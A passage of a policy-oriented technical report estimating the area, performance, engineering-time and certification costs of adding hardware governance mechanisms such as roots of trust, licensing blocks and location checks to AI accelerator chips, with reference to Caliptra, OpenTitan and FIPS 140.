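The best-documented example is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips that Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia established in 2022. Published figures for its size refer to different versions. In SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an engineer on the project says the root of trust takes up "well under 1mm2" on a 7-nanometre-class process. This figure is for the early 1.0 design, which left firmware updates and recovery to the rest of the chip.

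*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, gives 1,640,145 gates for the complete 2.1 subsystem. About 62 per cent of them are in the cryptographic engines and the logic that stores and moves keys. This version is much larger than the one the engineer described, with a second controller, recovery interfaces and cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. A gate count leaves out memory, which the chip maker has to add outside the subsystem (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification*, 2025).

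The CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes the design, also gives areas for the Caliptra core without the second controller. These figures come from synthesis, in which software translates a design into the cells of a particular factory process. They are better estimates than a rule of thumb would give, but they are not measurements of a finished chip.

| Caliptra version | Published size | Memory | Left out |
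|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1.0 core | "Well under" 1 mm² | Unstated | Update and recovery functions |
| 1.0 core, October 2023 | 0.337 mm² | 0.240 mm² | Fuses |
| 2.0 core, April 2025 | 0.491 mm² | 0.319 mm² | Fuses and ROM |
| 2.1 subsystem, October 2025 | 1,640,145 gates | Not counted | All memory |

Memory takes up 71 per cent of the 1.0 core and 65 per cent of the 2.0 core, so an estimate based on gates alone would miss most of the area. Slides from Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, list three working memories of 128 kilobytes each in version 1.0, so each takes up roughly 0.08 square millimetres.

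Nobody has published an area for the whole 2.1 subsystem, but it can be estimated from its parts. Bryankel does not define a gate. If each gate has four transistors, the 1.64 million gates of logic would take only 0.07 square millimetres at the H100's average density of about 100 million transistors per square millimetre. The 2.0 core gives a higher figure. It fits 1.56 million cells into 0.17 square millimetres of logic, and at that density 1.64 million gates would need 0.18, or 0.26 if gates fill 70 per cent of their region. The core's memory adds 0.32. The chip maker decides how much memory the second controller gets, so this estimate assumes another 0.32. Allowing 0.1 for the ROM, fuses and noise source brings the total to 1.0 square millimetre. The second controller's memory and the 0.1 allowance are guesses, which a vendor could quickly replace with real figures.

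A complete root of trust would add about 64 cents to the cost of each working die for the 800-square-millimetre GPU, or $640,000 over a million chips. On a $30,000 wafer, it would add about $1.30 even if the block did not shrink. These figures assume a vendor starting from nothing, but Nvidia and AMD already have most of the parts.

On a small accelerator with a 50-square-millimetre die, made on the same process with the same defect density, the same block adds 25 cents to a die cost of about $11.60. This is less than it adds on the GPU, because small dies waste less silicon, but it raises the cost of the die by 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the GPU. Cheap chips also tend to use older processes, on which gates are bigger. CHIPS Alliance reports that version 1.0 works on TSMC's 40-nanometre process at a quarter of the usual speed, but doesn't give its area.

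A small vendor would probably not want all of Caliptra 2.1. For example, it includes key management for self-encrypting storage drives, which is unrelated to proving an accelerator's identity. The full subsystem is a reasonable upper estimate for Level 2 on a modern process, but it would be a poor minimum requirement if the mandate's threshold were low enough to include cheap chips.

### Petrie's embedded blocks

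The embedded off-switches of Level 3 repeat a much smaller block thousands of times. Petrie starts from a compact circuit for checking signatures that has fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, plus a few for the rest of the block, this comes to under 40,000 transistors. With 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is at most

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%$$

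If the blocks are as dense as the rest of the chip, they take up 4 square millimetres and add about $2.55 to the cost of the die. Ansari also gives a figure of less than 1 per cent, but takes it from Petrie, so it is not an independent estimate.

The calculation is sound, but it is less clear whether a 9,000-gate block would be secure enough. Petrie's main design has no secret to steal, so it does not need the most expensive kind of protection, but an attacker could still try to disturb the circuit while it checks a licence. Duplicating each block to catch the resulting errors would double the share to 1 per cent.

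Petrie also suggests mixing in blocks that use a secret key and AES, a standard cipher, and cites an area of 20 square micrometres for a protected AES circuit on a 40-nanometre process. That figure looks too small by orders of magnitude, because only about 25 gates would fit in that space and even the smallest AES circuits need a couple of thousand. The claim that tens of thousands of such blocks would fit in 1 per cent of a die therefore needs to be recalculated.

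Petrie would also like some blocks to resist quantum computers, which could change the result substantially. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) reports that Caliptra's engine for that kind of cryptography has about 1.17 million gates. Ten thousand copies would need about 47 billion transistors, more than half the number in an H100. A slow circuit that only checked signatures would be far smaller than Caliptra's engine, which also creates them, but Petrie gives no size for one.

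### What protection against attack adds

An owner with physical access can attack a root of trust without breaking its cryptography. In a side-channel attack, the owner measures the chip's power consumption or radio emissions and uses them to work out the secret key. In a fault attack, the owner disturbs the chip, for instance with a voltage spike or a laser, so that it skips a check.

The usual defence against faults is to run each computation twice and compare the results. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, can run a second copy of its processor a few cycles behind the first. This more than doubles the processor's area, according to *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023), although the processor is only one part of the block.

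Closing side channels takes more chip area. The main technique, masking, splits each secret value into random shares and computes on them separately, so that no single measurement reveals the value. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) puts the area overhead at about six times for Caliptra's masked version of ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Much of this overhead may be avoidable. The paper's redesign of one step, modular reduction, uses 87 per cent fewer logic elements and 94 per cent fewer registers than Caliptra's version, and runs 12 times faster.

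Caliptra's engine masks only the first of the eight layers in one of ML-DSA's central operations. In the other seven, it shuffles the order of the work among 64 possibilities. The project's *AdamsBridge SCA Presentation* attributes this compromise to overhead, citing existing protections that multiply area times delay by up to 4,569. Even this mix of masking and shuffling has a fourfold latency overhead on some of the work.

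The sources disagree on the engine's size. Bryankel's 62 per cent comes to 1.02 million gates for all of Caliptra's cryptography and key handling, which is less than the 1.17 million that *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking* reports for this engine alone. The counts must be based on different versions or different definitions of a gate. An estimator who adds up gate counts from several papers could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

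Extra area does not guarantee extra security either. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (Ranney, Makaram and colleagues, 2026) tested one step of ML-KEM, a related standard for exchanging keys, on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for experiments. The heavily masked version still leaked enough for an attacker to recover the entire secret key. Widening the comparison in the unprotected version from 32 bits to 512 made it 16 times faster and used six times the logic. But it also raised the attacker's accuracy in telling a match from a mismatch from 63 per cent to 100, because the wider circuit gave off a clearer signal.

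On a large GPU, though, even heavy protection takes up little of the die. If the cryptographic logic in the Caliptra estimate had to grow sixfold on top of the protection it already has, the block would expand from 1.0 to 1.8 square millimetres and cost about $1.15 on the GPU. On the 50-square-millimetre chip, it would cost about 45 cents and take up nearly 4 per cent of the die.

### Measured losses of performance

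If a mechanism reduces a chip's throughput by a fraction *ℓ*, the buyer needs 1/(1 − *ℓ*) times as many chips for the same work. At a price *P*, the extra cost per chip is

$$P\,\frac{\ell}{1-\ell}$$

For a $30,000 accelerator, making up for a 1 per cent loss of performance costs $303, and making up for a 12 per cent loss costs about $4,100. The extra silicon costs very little by comparison.

The closest measurements are of confidential computing, a privacy mode in which a GPU encrypts its traffic with the main processor and other GPUs. This mode uses attestation, and its encryption resembles what a Level 4 interlock would do, although it is not a governance mechanism.

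Three studies compared the performance of Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with eight B200s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a single H100 rented from Google's cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also used one H100, but repeatedly swapped models in and out of its memory.

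Their headline percentages need converting before they can be compared. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 21.1 per cent for their larger model, but they divide the difference by the slower throughput, measured in confidential mode. Throughput fell from 994 tokens (word fragments) a second to 820, a loss of 17.5 per cent. In general, a gap *g* measured their way equals a loss of *g*/(1 + *g*). The table gives every result as a share of normal throughput.

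| Study | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Running a model, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Running a model on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Training on eight GPUs, standard 16-bit numbers | 10–12% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Training on eight GPUs, compact 8-bit numbers | About 19% |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | Running a model at a steady rate of requests | 15–17.5% |
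| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, H100 | Running models with frequent swapping | 31–41% |

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may prefer a low figure, but their method is careful. They changed only the confidential mode between runs and kept the host, disks and GPUs the same. They also explain why the results vary so much.

The first cause is a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds, which the encrypted command channel adds each time the main processor submits work to the GPU. If one step of a model normally takes *T* microseconds and needs *n* submissions, it takes about *T* + 12*n* microseconds in confidential mode. In one test, a step grew from 4.51 milliseconds to 6.79, which matches roughly 185 submissions. Bundling the submissions in software removes almost all of the delay. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, it cut the slowdown from 141 per cent to 4. The worst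 losses on a single GPU come from a related problem, in which the GPU waits while results are encrypted and copied. A software patch brought this loss below 1 per cent.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the command channel leads to the GPU System Processor, a general-purpose controller that Nvidia's chips have instead of a region reserved for security. Security experts interviewed for that work often favoured a reserved region because it is simpler to secure. One expert also described a trade-off between a chip's performance and its security, and said chip companies were very difficult to persuade.

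Encrypted traffic between GPUs is the other cause of the loss, and software cannot remove it. Encryption slowed the exchanges in which GPUs combine their results by about 10 per cent, and small messages took four times as long. Training depends heavily on these exchanges, so it loses more than a well-configured service that answers users' questions. The loss was also smaller for longer answers, falling on eight GPUs from 14 per cent at 256 tokens to about 1 per cent at 2,048. The arithmetic inside each GPU was almost unaffected.

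The H100 results fit this account, though the hardware and software differ too much to prove it. Swapping models is slow because every model has to cross an encrypted link into the GPU's memory. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of the performance losses they measured, but they found that the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. They recommend starting with 15 to 25 per cent spare capacity.

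### How far the low figures reach

Level 1 has almost no effect on area or speed if the chip already holds a key. Even under the pessimistic assumption that a location check stops the whole accelerator for 10 milliseconds every hour, the loss would be 0.0003 per cent. Level 2 needs the root of trust, which takes up about a square millimetre. Signing runs alongside the main computation, so there is no reason to expect a noticeable slowdown. However, Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation itself, and if a vendor offers attestation only with confidential mode, customers would also have to accept the losses in the table.

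A firmware licence at Level 3 adds little silicon beyond some protected memory. Petrie estimates that the embedded blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the chip's area, but nobody has measured their effect on speed. Each block sits on a path that data must take, and a block in the wrong place could lower the whole chip's clock speed. Petrie proposes putting the blocks in places where signals arrive earlier than they need to. Only a trial layout of a real accelerator could show whether 10,000 such places exist.

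None of the low figures applies to Level 4. Ansari says the published literature has not addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. The nearest evidence is the 10 to 19 per cent loss in confidential training, which covers only encryption. The inspection and spot checks of a Level 4 system would add to that loss. The measurements also cover at most one server with eight GPUs, while large training runs use thousands of servers. Confidential mode currently blocks the direct route by which GPUs in different servers exchange data, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the performance loss from using an indirect route.

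The area of a Level 4 system is just as uncertain. Caliptra could serve as the core of a guarantee processor, but it is not built to encrypt an accelerator's traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a modern server processor can encrypt about 14 gigabytes a second. Encrypting the H100's 900 gigabytes a second of traffic with neighbouring GPUs would take about 65 such cores, so the interlock would need dedicated encryption circuits. Nvidia has these circuits on the links between its own GPUs, but a vendor without them would have to design or buy them.

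## Estimating the design work and the delay to market

A block that adds 64 cents of silicon to a die can still delay the chip by months. Engineers have to choose the block, connect it to everything around it, check the result and load secret keys into every unit. Most of this is a fixed cost in salaries. Whether it also delays the launch depends on when the vendor starts. If the security work takes *w* months and the planned tape-out is *s* months away, the tape-out slips by

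$$\max(0,\; w - s)$$

A year of security work causes no delay if it begins at the start of a two-year project and the vendor has the staff to do it alongside everything else. If the same work begins six months before tape-out, it delays tape-out by six months.

### Architecture and the choice of block

The chip's architects begin by deciding where the mechanism sits, what it can observe and what it can stop. Levels 1 and 2 require a root of trust and a way to send signed messages off the chip. Level 3 involves more of the design because an expired licence has to halt or slow the accelerator, and the teams responsible for the computing circuits must agree on how. Mistakes at this stage are the most expensive. For example, if the architects leave the owner a way to reset the usage meter, later teams will follow the design, building and testing a meter that doesn't work.

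The vendor can then license the block from a commercial supplier, such as Rambus or Synopsys, and pay for support along with the circuits. It can also reuse an open design, such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, without a licence fee, or design its own, which gives it full control but makes it responsible for every flaw. A startup without security specialists would be unwise to design its own, and would still have plenty of work to do with a free block.

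### What a vendor has to supply with Caliptra

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* shows how much design work Caliptra leaves to the chip vendor. Caliptra comes as a digital design without the parts that depend on a particular factory or product. The vendor's integration engineers have to provide these, with help from the memory, analog and manufacturing teams.

| What the vendor supplies | What can go wrong |
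|---|---|
| Two secret keys, wired into the design just before tape-out (the chip can generate one of them itself) | Staff leak a key, or test circuits expose it |
| Fuses for each chip's secret seed, and circuits to write them | A debugging route lets the owner read or replace the seed |
| A noise source for random numbers | Poor noise weakens the protections, or the chip fails to start |
| Working memory and its repair circuits | The memory cannot respond within one clock cycle |
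| A clock generated on the chip, with defences against interference | The owner stops or disturbs the clock to skip a security check |
| Timing and protective cells from the factory's own library | Design software removes the protective duplicates |
| A unique identity for each component on the chip's internal bus | One component impersonates another |
| A fingerprint of all changeable firmware and settings | Unrecorded firmware escapes attestation |
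| An identity certificate for each chip | Factory staff clone an identity or sign a false certificate |

The first two rows depend on each other. Each chip's fuses hold its own random seed in scrambled form, and Caliptra needs the wired-in key to unscramble it. Unless the chip generates that key itself, all chips made from the same masks share it. If the key leaked, anyone who could read a chip's fuses could reconstruct that chip's identity, and a firmware update couldn't replace the key because it is part of the wiring.

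For most items, CHIPS Alliance accepts a written statement from the vendor that it has met the requirement. Five of the fuse requirements call for tests on finished silicon. Relying mostly on vendor statements limits the paperwork for a company protecting its own product, but a regulator may want someone else to check.

### Verification and layout

Verification engineers simulate the design before manufacturing begins. OpenTitan's developers, for example, run more than 40,000 tests a night, according to Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023), and the tests exercise over 90 per cent of the design. A vendor that reuses a block also gets the block's tests, but has to write new ones for every connection between the block and the rest of the chip. Signals that cross between parts running on different clocks need particular care, because they can arrive at the wrong moment and leave a circuit in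 an undefined state.

Security reviewers go beyond ordinary tests of whether a block works and look for ways to make it misbehave. In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to review version 0.9 of Caliptra's boot code and firmware. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists 26 vulnerabilities, all of which the Caliptra team addressed before publication. The review included the ROM, which can't be rewritten once a chip is made. A vendor that had already taped out with version 0.9 could have fixed the firmware flaws with an update, but not any flaws in the ROM.

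Layout engineers then turn the verified logic into a physical arrangement of cells and wires, using software that saves space by removing anything redundant. This can strip protections from security circuits. Caliptra, for example, duplicates some of its logic to catch fault attacks, and the software can remove the second copy. Vendors therefore have to mark the cells that the software must not remove, then compare the finished circuit with the original design. If they skip the comparison, a chip that has lost these protections may still pass every functional test.

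### Firmware and factory keys

The firmware team writes the code that answers location pings, signs attestations or checks licences. The team can start on a simulated chip before tape-out and continue while the factory makes the real one, so this need not delay the hardware. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, says a location update for Nvidia's chips would not be "that much work". The same article notes that secure geofencing may need more extensive technical changes.

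Manufacturing staff write a secret random seed into each chip's fuses, collect the public key that the chip derives from it, and issue a certificate that links the key to that chip. CHIPS Alliance warns vendors that, at this stage, they must prevent seeds from leaking or being copied into more than one device, and certificates from being issued to devices that should not have them.

Copied seeds would be especially damaging under a location rule, because one chip could answer pings for another. The vendor therefore needs secure rooms, trusted equipment and records to check that the number of certificates matches the number of chips. A large company may already have a production line like this. A startup usually relies on subcontractors to package and test its chips, and would have to pay them to meet the same standard. Meeting such a standard would have raised the cost of an Infineon microcontroller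 from $2 to $5.

### Testing and the second tape-out

Some faults show up only when the first chips arrive and engineers can measure what they previously could only simulate. For example, Caliptra tests the noise source of its random number generator at start-up and discards samples that look insufficiently random. If the test thresholds are too strict for the noise that the real silicon produces, the chip may never finish booting. CHIPS Alliance made the thresholds adjustable, so a vendor can usually correct this without new masks, but it still recommends measuring the noise on the actual silicon before choosing the thresholds.

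Security laboratories also attack the samples. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested the chip. The team exposed the silicon with chemical etching and precision milling, and located the critical circuits by the faint light they emit. It then tried to extract keys from side channels and to disrupt the chip with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The evaluation produced several hardening measures that will benefit "future tape-outs", according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. Improvements to circuits have to wait for new masks, even if the laboratory finds the need for them early.

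A serious flaw forces the vendor to tape out again before it can sell anything. Engineers can sometimes confine the correction to the wiring and replace only a few masks, but they still have to wait for the factory and repeat the tests. If the mechanism raises the probability of a second tape-out by *p*, and each one takes *R* months, the expected delay is

$$p \times R$$

Suppose the added probability is 5 per cent and the delay is six months. The expected delay is then 0.3 months, or about nine days. That average is useful to a regulator adding up costs across an industry, or to a vendor with many products, but a startup with one chip would realistically face either no delay or a delay of six months.

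### The added work in proportion

The extra work should be compared with the total cost of designing the chip, but both sides of that comparison are hard to source. Chip companies' accounts give research spending for the whole firm and seldom for a single design, and suppliers of security blocks generally negotiate their fees in private. An outsider can still see which inputs matter. If *E* engineers work for *y* years at an annual cost *s*, the licence fee is *L* and the whole design costs *D*, the mechanism's share is

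$$\frac{E\,y\,s + L}{D}$$

CBO budgets $240,000 a year for each additional export-control official, and an experienced chip engineer presumably costs more. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, ten engineers working for 18 months would cost $4.5 million. An assumed licence fee of $1 million brings the total to $5.5 million, which is 1.1 per cent of a $500 million design budget and 11 per cent of a $50 million one. Every input except CBO's is a placeholder for a vendor's own figure, and a second tape-out would add to the total.

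IAPS suggests that a location update might cost less than $1 million. As a rough check, $1 million would pay for between six and seven engineers for six months at the same salary. That is plausible for a vendor that already has protected keys and only has to support one or two generations of chip, but it leaves little for independent testing.

An estimate should also subtract work that vendors would do without a mandate. After talking to engineers on the Caliptra project, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips supplied to their data centres. A startup that hopes to sell to either company would then need most of Level 2 anyway. The cost of the mandate would be the cost of any further requirements for these vendors, plus the full cost for vendors that sell only to other customers.

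### Why the published timelines differ

Published estimates range from three months to eight years, largely because they describe different jobs.

The shortest estimate comes from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* and covers firmware licensing on a chip whose hardware already suits it. Petrie compares the job with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some of its GPUs in 2021, and thinks licensing is probably simpler because the chip doesn't have to detect what kind of program it is running. The longest estimate combines the time needed to harden the security of AI chips with a further four years until such chips are in wide use. The first figure comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne and co-authors wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Ansari attributes the second to the same report. *Mechanisms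 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives separate figures for modifying existing equipment and for making new chips.

| Source | Time | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a robust version | Firmware licensing on suitable hardware |
| IAPS, in Transformer | As little as 6 months | Location checks on existing Nvidia chips |
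| Critics of the Act, in Transformer | 2–3 years | A major change of chip architecture |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1–3 years | A secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 2–5 years | New chips with stronger security, including time to replace the stock |
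| CNAS | 18 months to 4 years | Hardened security features, developed by leading firms |
| Aarne and co-authors, cited by Ansari | A further 4 years | Wide deployment |

The six-month figures assume that the needed hardware is already in place. Nvidia's software suggests that six months is optimistic but not absurd. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had called location telemetry technically feasible to develop, and the company made its Fleet Intelligence software generally available a year later. Location may not have taken the whole year, since the software also monitors power use and temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. But the software is optional, and securing a compulsory version against tampering by the chip's owner would take more work.

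The Chip Security Act's original 180-day deadline therefore matched the best case for firmware and left no time for setbacks. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) replaced it with one year.

The two-to-three-year figure covers a normal hardware project, from architecture to finished chips. But Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, presumably because its teams work on several generations at once. When a new hardware rule arrives, the next product may already be close to tape-out and the one after that well under way. A large vendor can put the mechanism into the first design still open to change, whereas a startup may have only one design.

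CNAS assumes a stronger adversary. It expects vendors to close the functional gaps in current chips with "moderate development effort" and treats tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware as the main difficulty. Its low estimate of 18 months also assumes that a leading firm works hard on the problem. Forecasting AI Futures attributes a longer range to the same CNAS report, four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips, but CNAS's summary gives four years as the upper limit. An estimator who quotes either figure should name the level of protection.

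The deployment figures answer a regulator's question. A vendor has to comply when it sells the chip, but a regulator who wants most of the world's computing power to have the mechanism must wait for new chips to outnumber old ones. If total computing power multiplies by *g* each year and nobody retires old chips, the share installed in the past *t* years is

$$1 - g^{-t}$$

If computing power doubles every year, chips with the mechanism provide 75 per cent of it after two years and 94 per cent after four. If it grows by 50 per cent a year, they provide 56 and 80 per cent. Much of the disagreement over deployment could therefore come from different assumptions about growth and about how much coverage is enough. Neither assumption affects a vendor's engineering costs, so the extra four years do not belong in an estimate of the delay to a product.

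### OpenTitan, from announcement to shipping

Most of these timelines are forecasts, but OpenTitan's is historical. Google started the project in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company, and announced it in November 2019. The dates below come from OpenTitan's published project history.

| Date | Milestone | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Public announcement | 0 |
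| June 2023 | Engineers freeze the digital design of the first chip | 43 |
| February 2024 | Validated chips become available | 51 |
| February 2025 | Production begins | 63 |
| March 2026 | The chip ships in Chromebooks | 76 |

OpenTitan's design took more than three and a half years of public development, and the team then needed another 33 months to get it into a product. When the team froze the design, the project had 1.5 million lines of code, a third of them describing hardware. The factory first made a small batch of engineering samples so that the team could test real silicon before committing to large volumes. In *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), Google expected Chromebooks with the chip that year, but it did not announce them until March 2026, in *OpenTitan shipping in production*. At that point, it expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later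 in 2026.

An accelerator vendor would need less than six years to add a root of trust. OpenTitan's first product is a separate chip, and the partners worked out how to develop security hardware in the open while they built it. They also included secure boot that resists attacks by quantum computers. Later users can skip much of this work, and Caliptra already reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits. Rivos, a chip startup that was among the partners by June 2023, announced in October 2025 that it had securely loaded keys into a root of trust based on Darjeeling, the OpenTitan version for use inside larger chips.

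The record is most useful as a warning to anyone planning to design a block from scratch and as evidence about the later stages, where more than two years passed between validated chips and a product on sale. A vendor that adds a finished block to its accelerator avoids some of that wait, because the accelerator has to be manufactured and tested anyway.

### A vendor six months from tape-out

Suppose a law takes effect one year after enactment, and on the day of enactment a vendor is six months from taping out a new accelerator and needs another nine months to reach first sale. On its existing schedule, the vendor would tape out in month 6 and start selling in month 15, three months after the law takes effect. If the law applies at the point of sale or export, as the Chip Security Act would, the chip would have to comply even though its design was finished before the deadline.

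The vendor's first problem is not knowing what to build. Under Huizenga's June 2026 text, the Secretary of Commerce has up to 210 days (about month 7) to tell Congress which mechanisms the department plans to propose, and up to 270 days (about month 9) to publish a proposed rule. The vendor may have to finish its hardware a month before the department names a mechanism.

At Level 1, a vendor whose chip has a protected key and replaceable firmware can tape out on schedule. If its engineers start when the proposed rule appears and take six months, the firmware is ready in month 15, just as sales begin. If they wait for the final rule in month 12, the launch slips by three months. Before tape-out, the vendor should confirm that its key and signing circuits work, because it cannot add them later.

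Without a protected key, the vendor has three worse choices. It can delay the tape-out to add a root of trust. If that takes a year from enactment, the chip goes on sale in month 21, six months late. It can keep the original schedule by putting a security chip on the circuit board, but a smuggler might separate it from the AI chip. Or it can rely on audits, which the June text allows but a universal mandate for an on-chip mechanism would rule out.

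Level 3 also splits into a firmware case and a hardware case. Firmware licensing could follow the same six-month schedule, provided the chip already has write-once memory for used licences, a meter that the owner cannot reset and a way to halt the computation. The vendor has until month 6 to check whether it does. Adding spare fuses at that stage is a modest change, though it still alters a layout that other teams consider finished. If CNAS's range for hardened features applied to new licensing hardware, and the time ran from enactment to tape-out, the vendor would tape out between months 18 and 48.

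| Requirement | Vendor's choice | First sale | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, key present | Start firmware at the proposed rule | Month 15 | None |
| Level 1, key present | Wait for the final rule | Month 18 | 3 months |
| Level 1, no key | Hold the tape-out and add a root of trust | Month 21 | 6 months |
| Level 3, suitable hardware present | License through firmware, starting at the proposed rule | Month 15 | None |
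| Level 3, new hardware needed | Hold the tape-out for 18 months to 4 years of development | Months 27–57 | 12–42 months |

These figures exclude certification and any second tape-out. Few vendors would accept the delay in the last row, since competitors would have released newer chips by then. A large company would more likely abandon the product in the regulated market and put the mechanism into its next generation, while a startup would need an exemption or a longer transition.

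The June text would probably not put a vendor in that position at first. It limits the initial requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and hardware without a prototype would be hard to describe that way. Stronger mechanisms would come through a second stage, in which the Secretary has up to two years from enactment to assess them and up to two more to require any found appropriate. Our vendor, however, would start its next design soon after month 6 and, at the usual two to three years, tape out between months 30 and 42. If the assessment were published in month 24, the vendor would again be between six and 18 months from tape-out.

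## Certifying the mechanism: FIPS 140 and Common Criteria

The delay estimates for the vendor six months from tape-out assume that it can start selling as soon as the chip works. If the law also requires an independent certificate before the first sale, waiting for it could add between a month and about two years.

A regulator has good reason to ask for a certificate, because weak and strong mechanisms behave alike in normal use. For example, a chip whose key a smuggler can copy still responds normally to a location ping. Vendors also have little commercial reason to look for such flaws, since the mechanism constrains their customers. If the regulator accepted a vendor's written assurance, as CHIPS Alliance does for Caliptra, it would have to trust the company it regulates.

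The nearest existing scheme is FIPS 140, the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that encrypts data, signs it or manages keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which was announced in 1995 and issues the certificates. Before then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each government office had to assess encryption products itself, and vendors had to support every assessment. Accelerator vendors would face the same duplication if a universal mandate left each country to test chips on its own.

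The programme accepts modules from any country, according to NIST's *Archived Notices*, but a certificate does not override American bans on buying from particular companies. JN TASS, a Beijing firm, received a certificate in November 2026.

### From security block to certificate

The vendor first draws the module's boundary. The laboratory tests what is inside it and largely ignores the rest of the chip. On an accelerator, the boundary could enclose the entire GPU or only the root of trust. Jason Lawlor of the testing laboratory Lightship Security recommends the "smallest usable boundary" and warns that a larger one earns no extra credit (Lawlor, *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, 2025). Nvidia appears to have tried both approaches. On NIST's list of active certificates, one Nvidia module is the "H100 Tensor Core GPU" and another is only a security controller, the Vera PSC.

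The next step is algorithm testing, in which the module receives test inputs for each cryptographic algorithm and the tester compares its outputs with the correct answers. The random number generator needs a separate entropy validation, for which the vendor submits samples of the chip's raw noise and explains how the chip collects it. Lawlor advises vendors to do both early, which is sound advice for a chip because a mistake in a hardware algorithm may require new masks.

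The vendor then freezes its code and gives the design documents and source code to one of 23 accredited laboratories. According to NIST, FIPS 140-3, the current version, takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. A companion standard divides these requirements into statements that must be true of the module. For each statement, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the test the laboratory must perform. Lawlor tells vendors to expect a demand for complete conformance, since there is no partial pass.

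After testing, the laboratory sends its report to the CMVP and pays the government's fee. The module moves from a public list of implementations under test to a list of modules in process. Reviewers send questions about the report, the laboratory and vendor answer them, and the CMVP issues a certificate that normally lasts five years.

That certificate covers specific versions of the hardware and firmware. When the vendor changes something, it has to choose among a dozen submission routes, and the government's fee depends on the route.

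| Change | NIST fee, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Correction to the vendor's details | None |
| Fix for a publicly listed vulnerability | $2,500 |
| Change that does not affect security | $2,500 |
| Transfer of a validated block to another chip | $2,500 |
| Larger update to a validated module | $5,500 |
| Full submission of a new module | $16,000–19,000 |

A certificate can also lapse early without any change to the chip. At the end of 2017, NIST moved modules to its historical list if they still used certain older methods of encrypting keys. Software vendors can replace an algorithm that NIST has retired, but chip vendors can't change the circuits in chips they have already sold. This is a serious risk for accelerators designed now, because NIST has recently approved the quantum-resistant standards ML-DSA and ML-KEM.

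### The four FIPS security levels

FIPS 140 has four security levels, which are unrelated to Levels 1 to 4 of the governance requirements. Each FIPS level adds requirements to the one below it across 11 areas, including physical security, self-tests and key handling. Physical security matters most when the chip's owner is the adversary.

| FIPS level | Physical protection of a hardware module |
|---|---|
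| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Coatings or seals that reveal tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; the module wipes its keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of entry from any direction, with wiping of keys, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The overall level is the lowest that a module reaches in any area, so it doesn't show how the module did in each one. NIST's *Certificate #5085* gives the security processor in AMD's "Turin" chips an overall level of 1, although the module reached Level 3 for firmware security and Level 2 for life-cycle management. The certificate lists non-invasive security, the area that covers side-channel attacks, as "N/A".

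Nvidia's H100 is validated at FIPS 140 overall Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the validation. The tamper evidence required at Level 2 helps only if someone inspects the chips, so a mandate aimed at smugglers would need at least Level 3. Nvidia, the best-resourced vendor in the industry, has not certified the H100 to that level.

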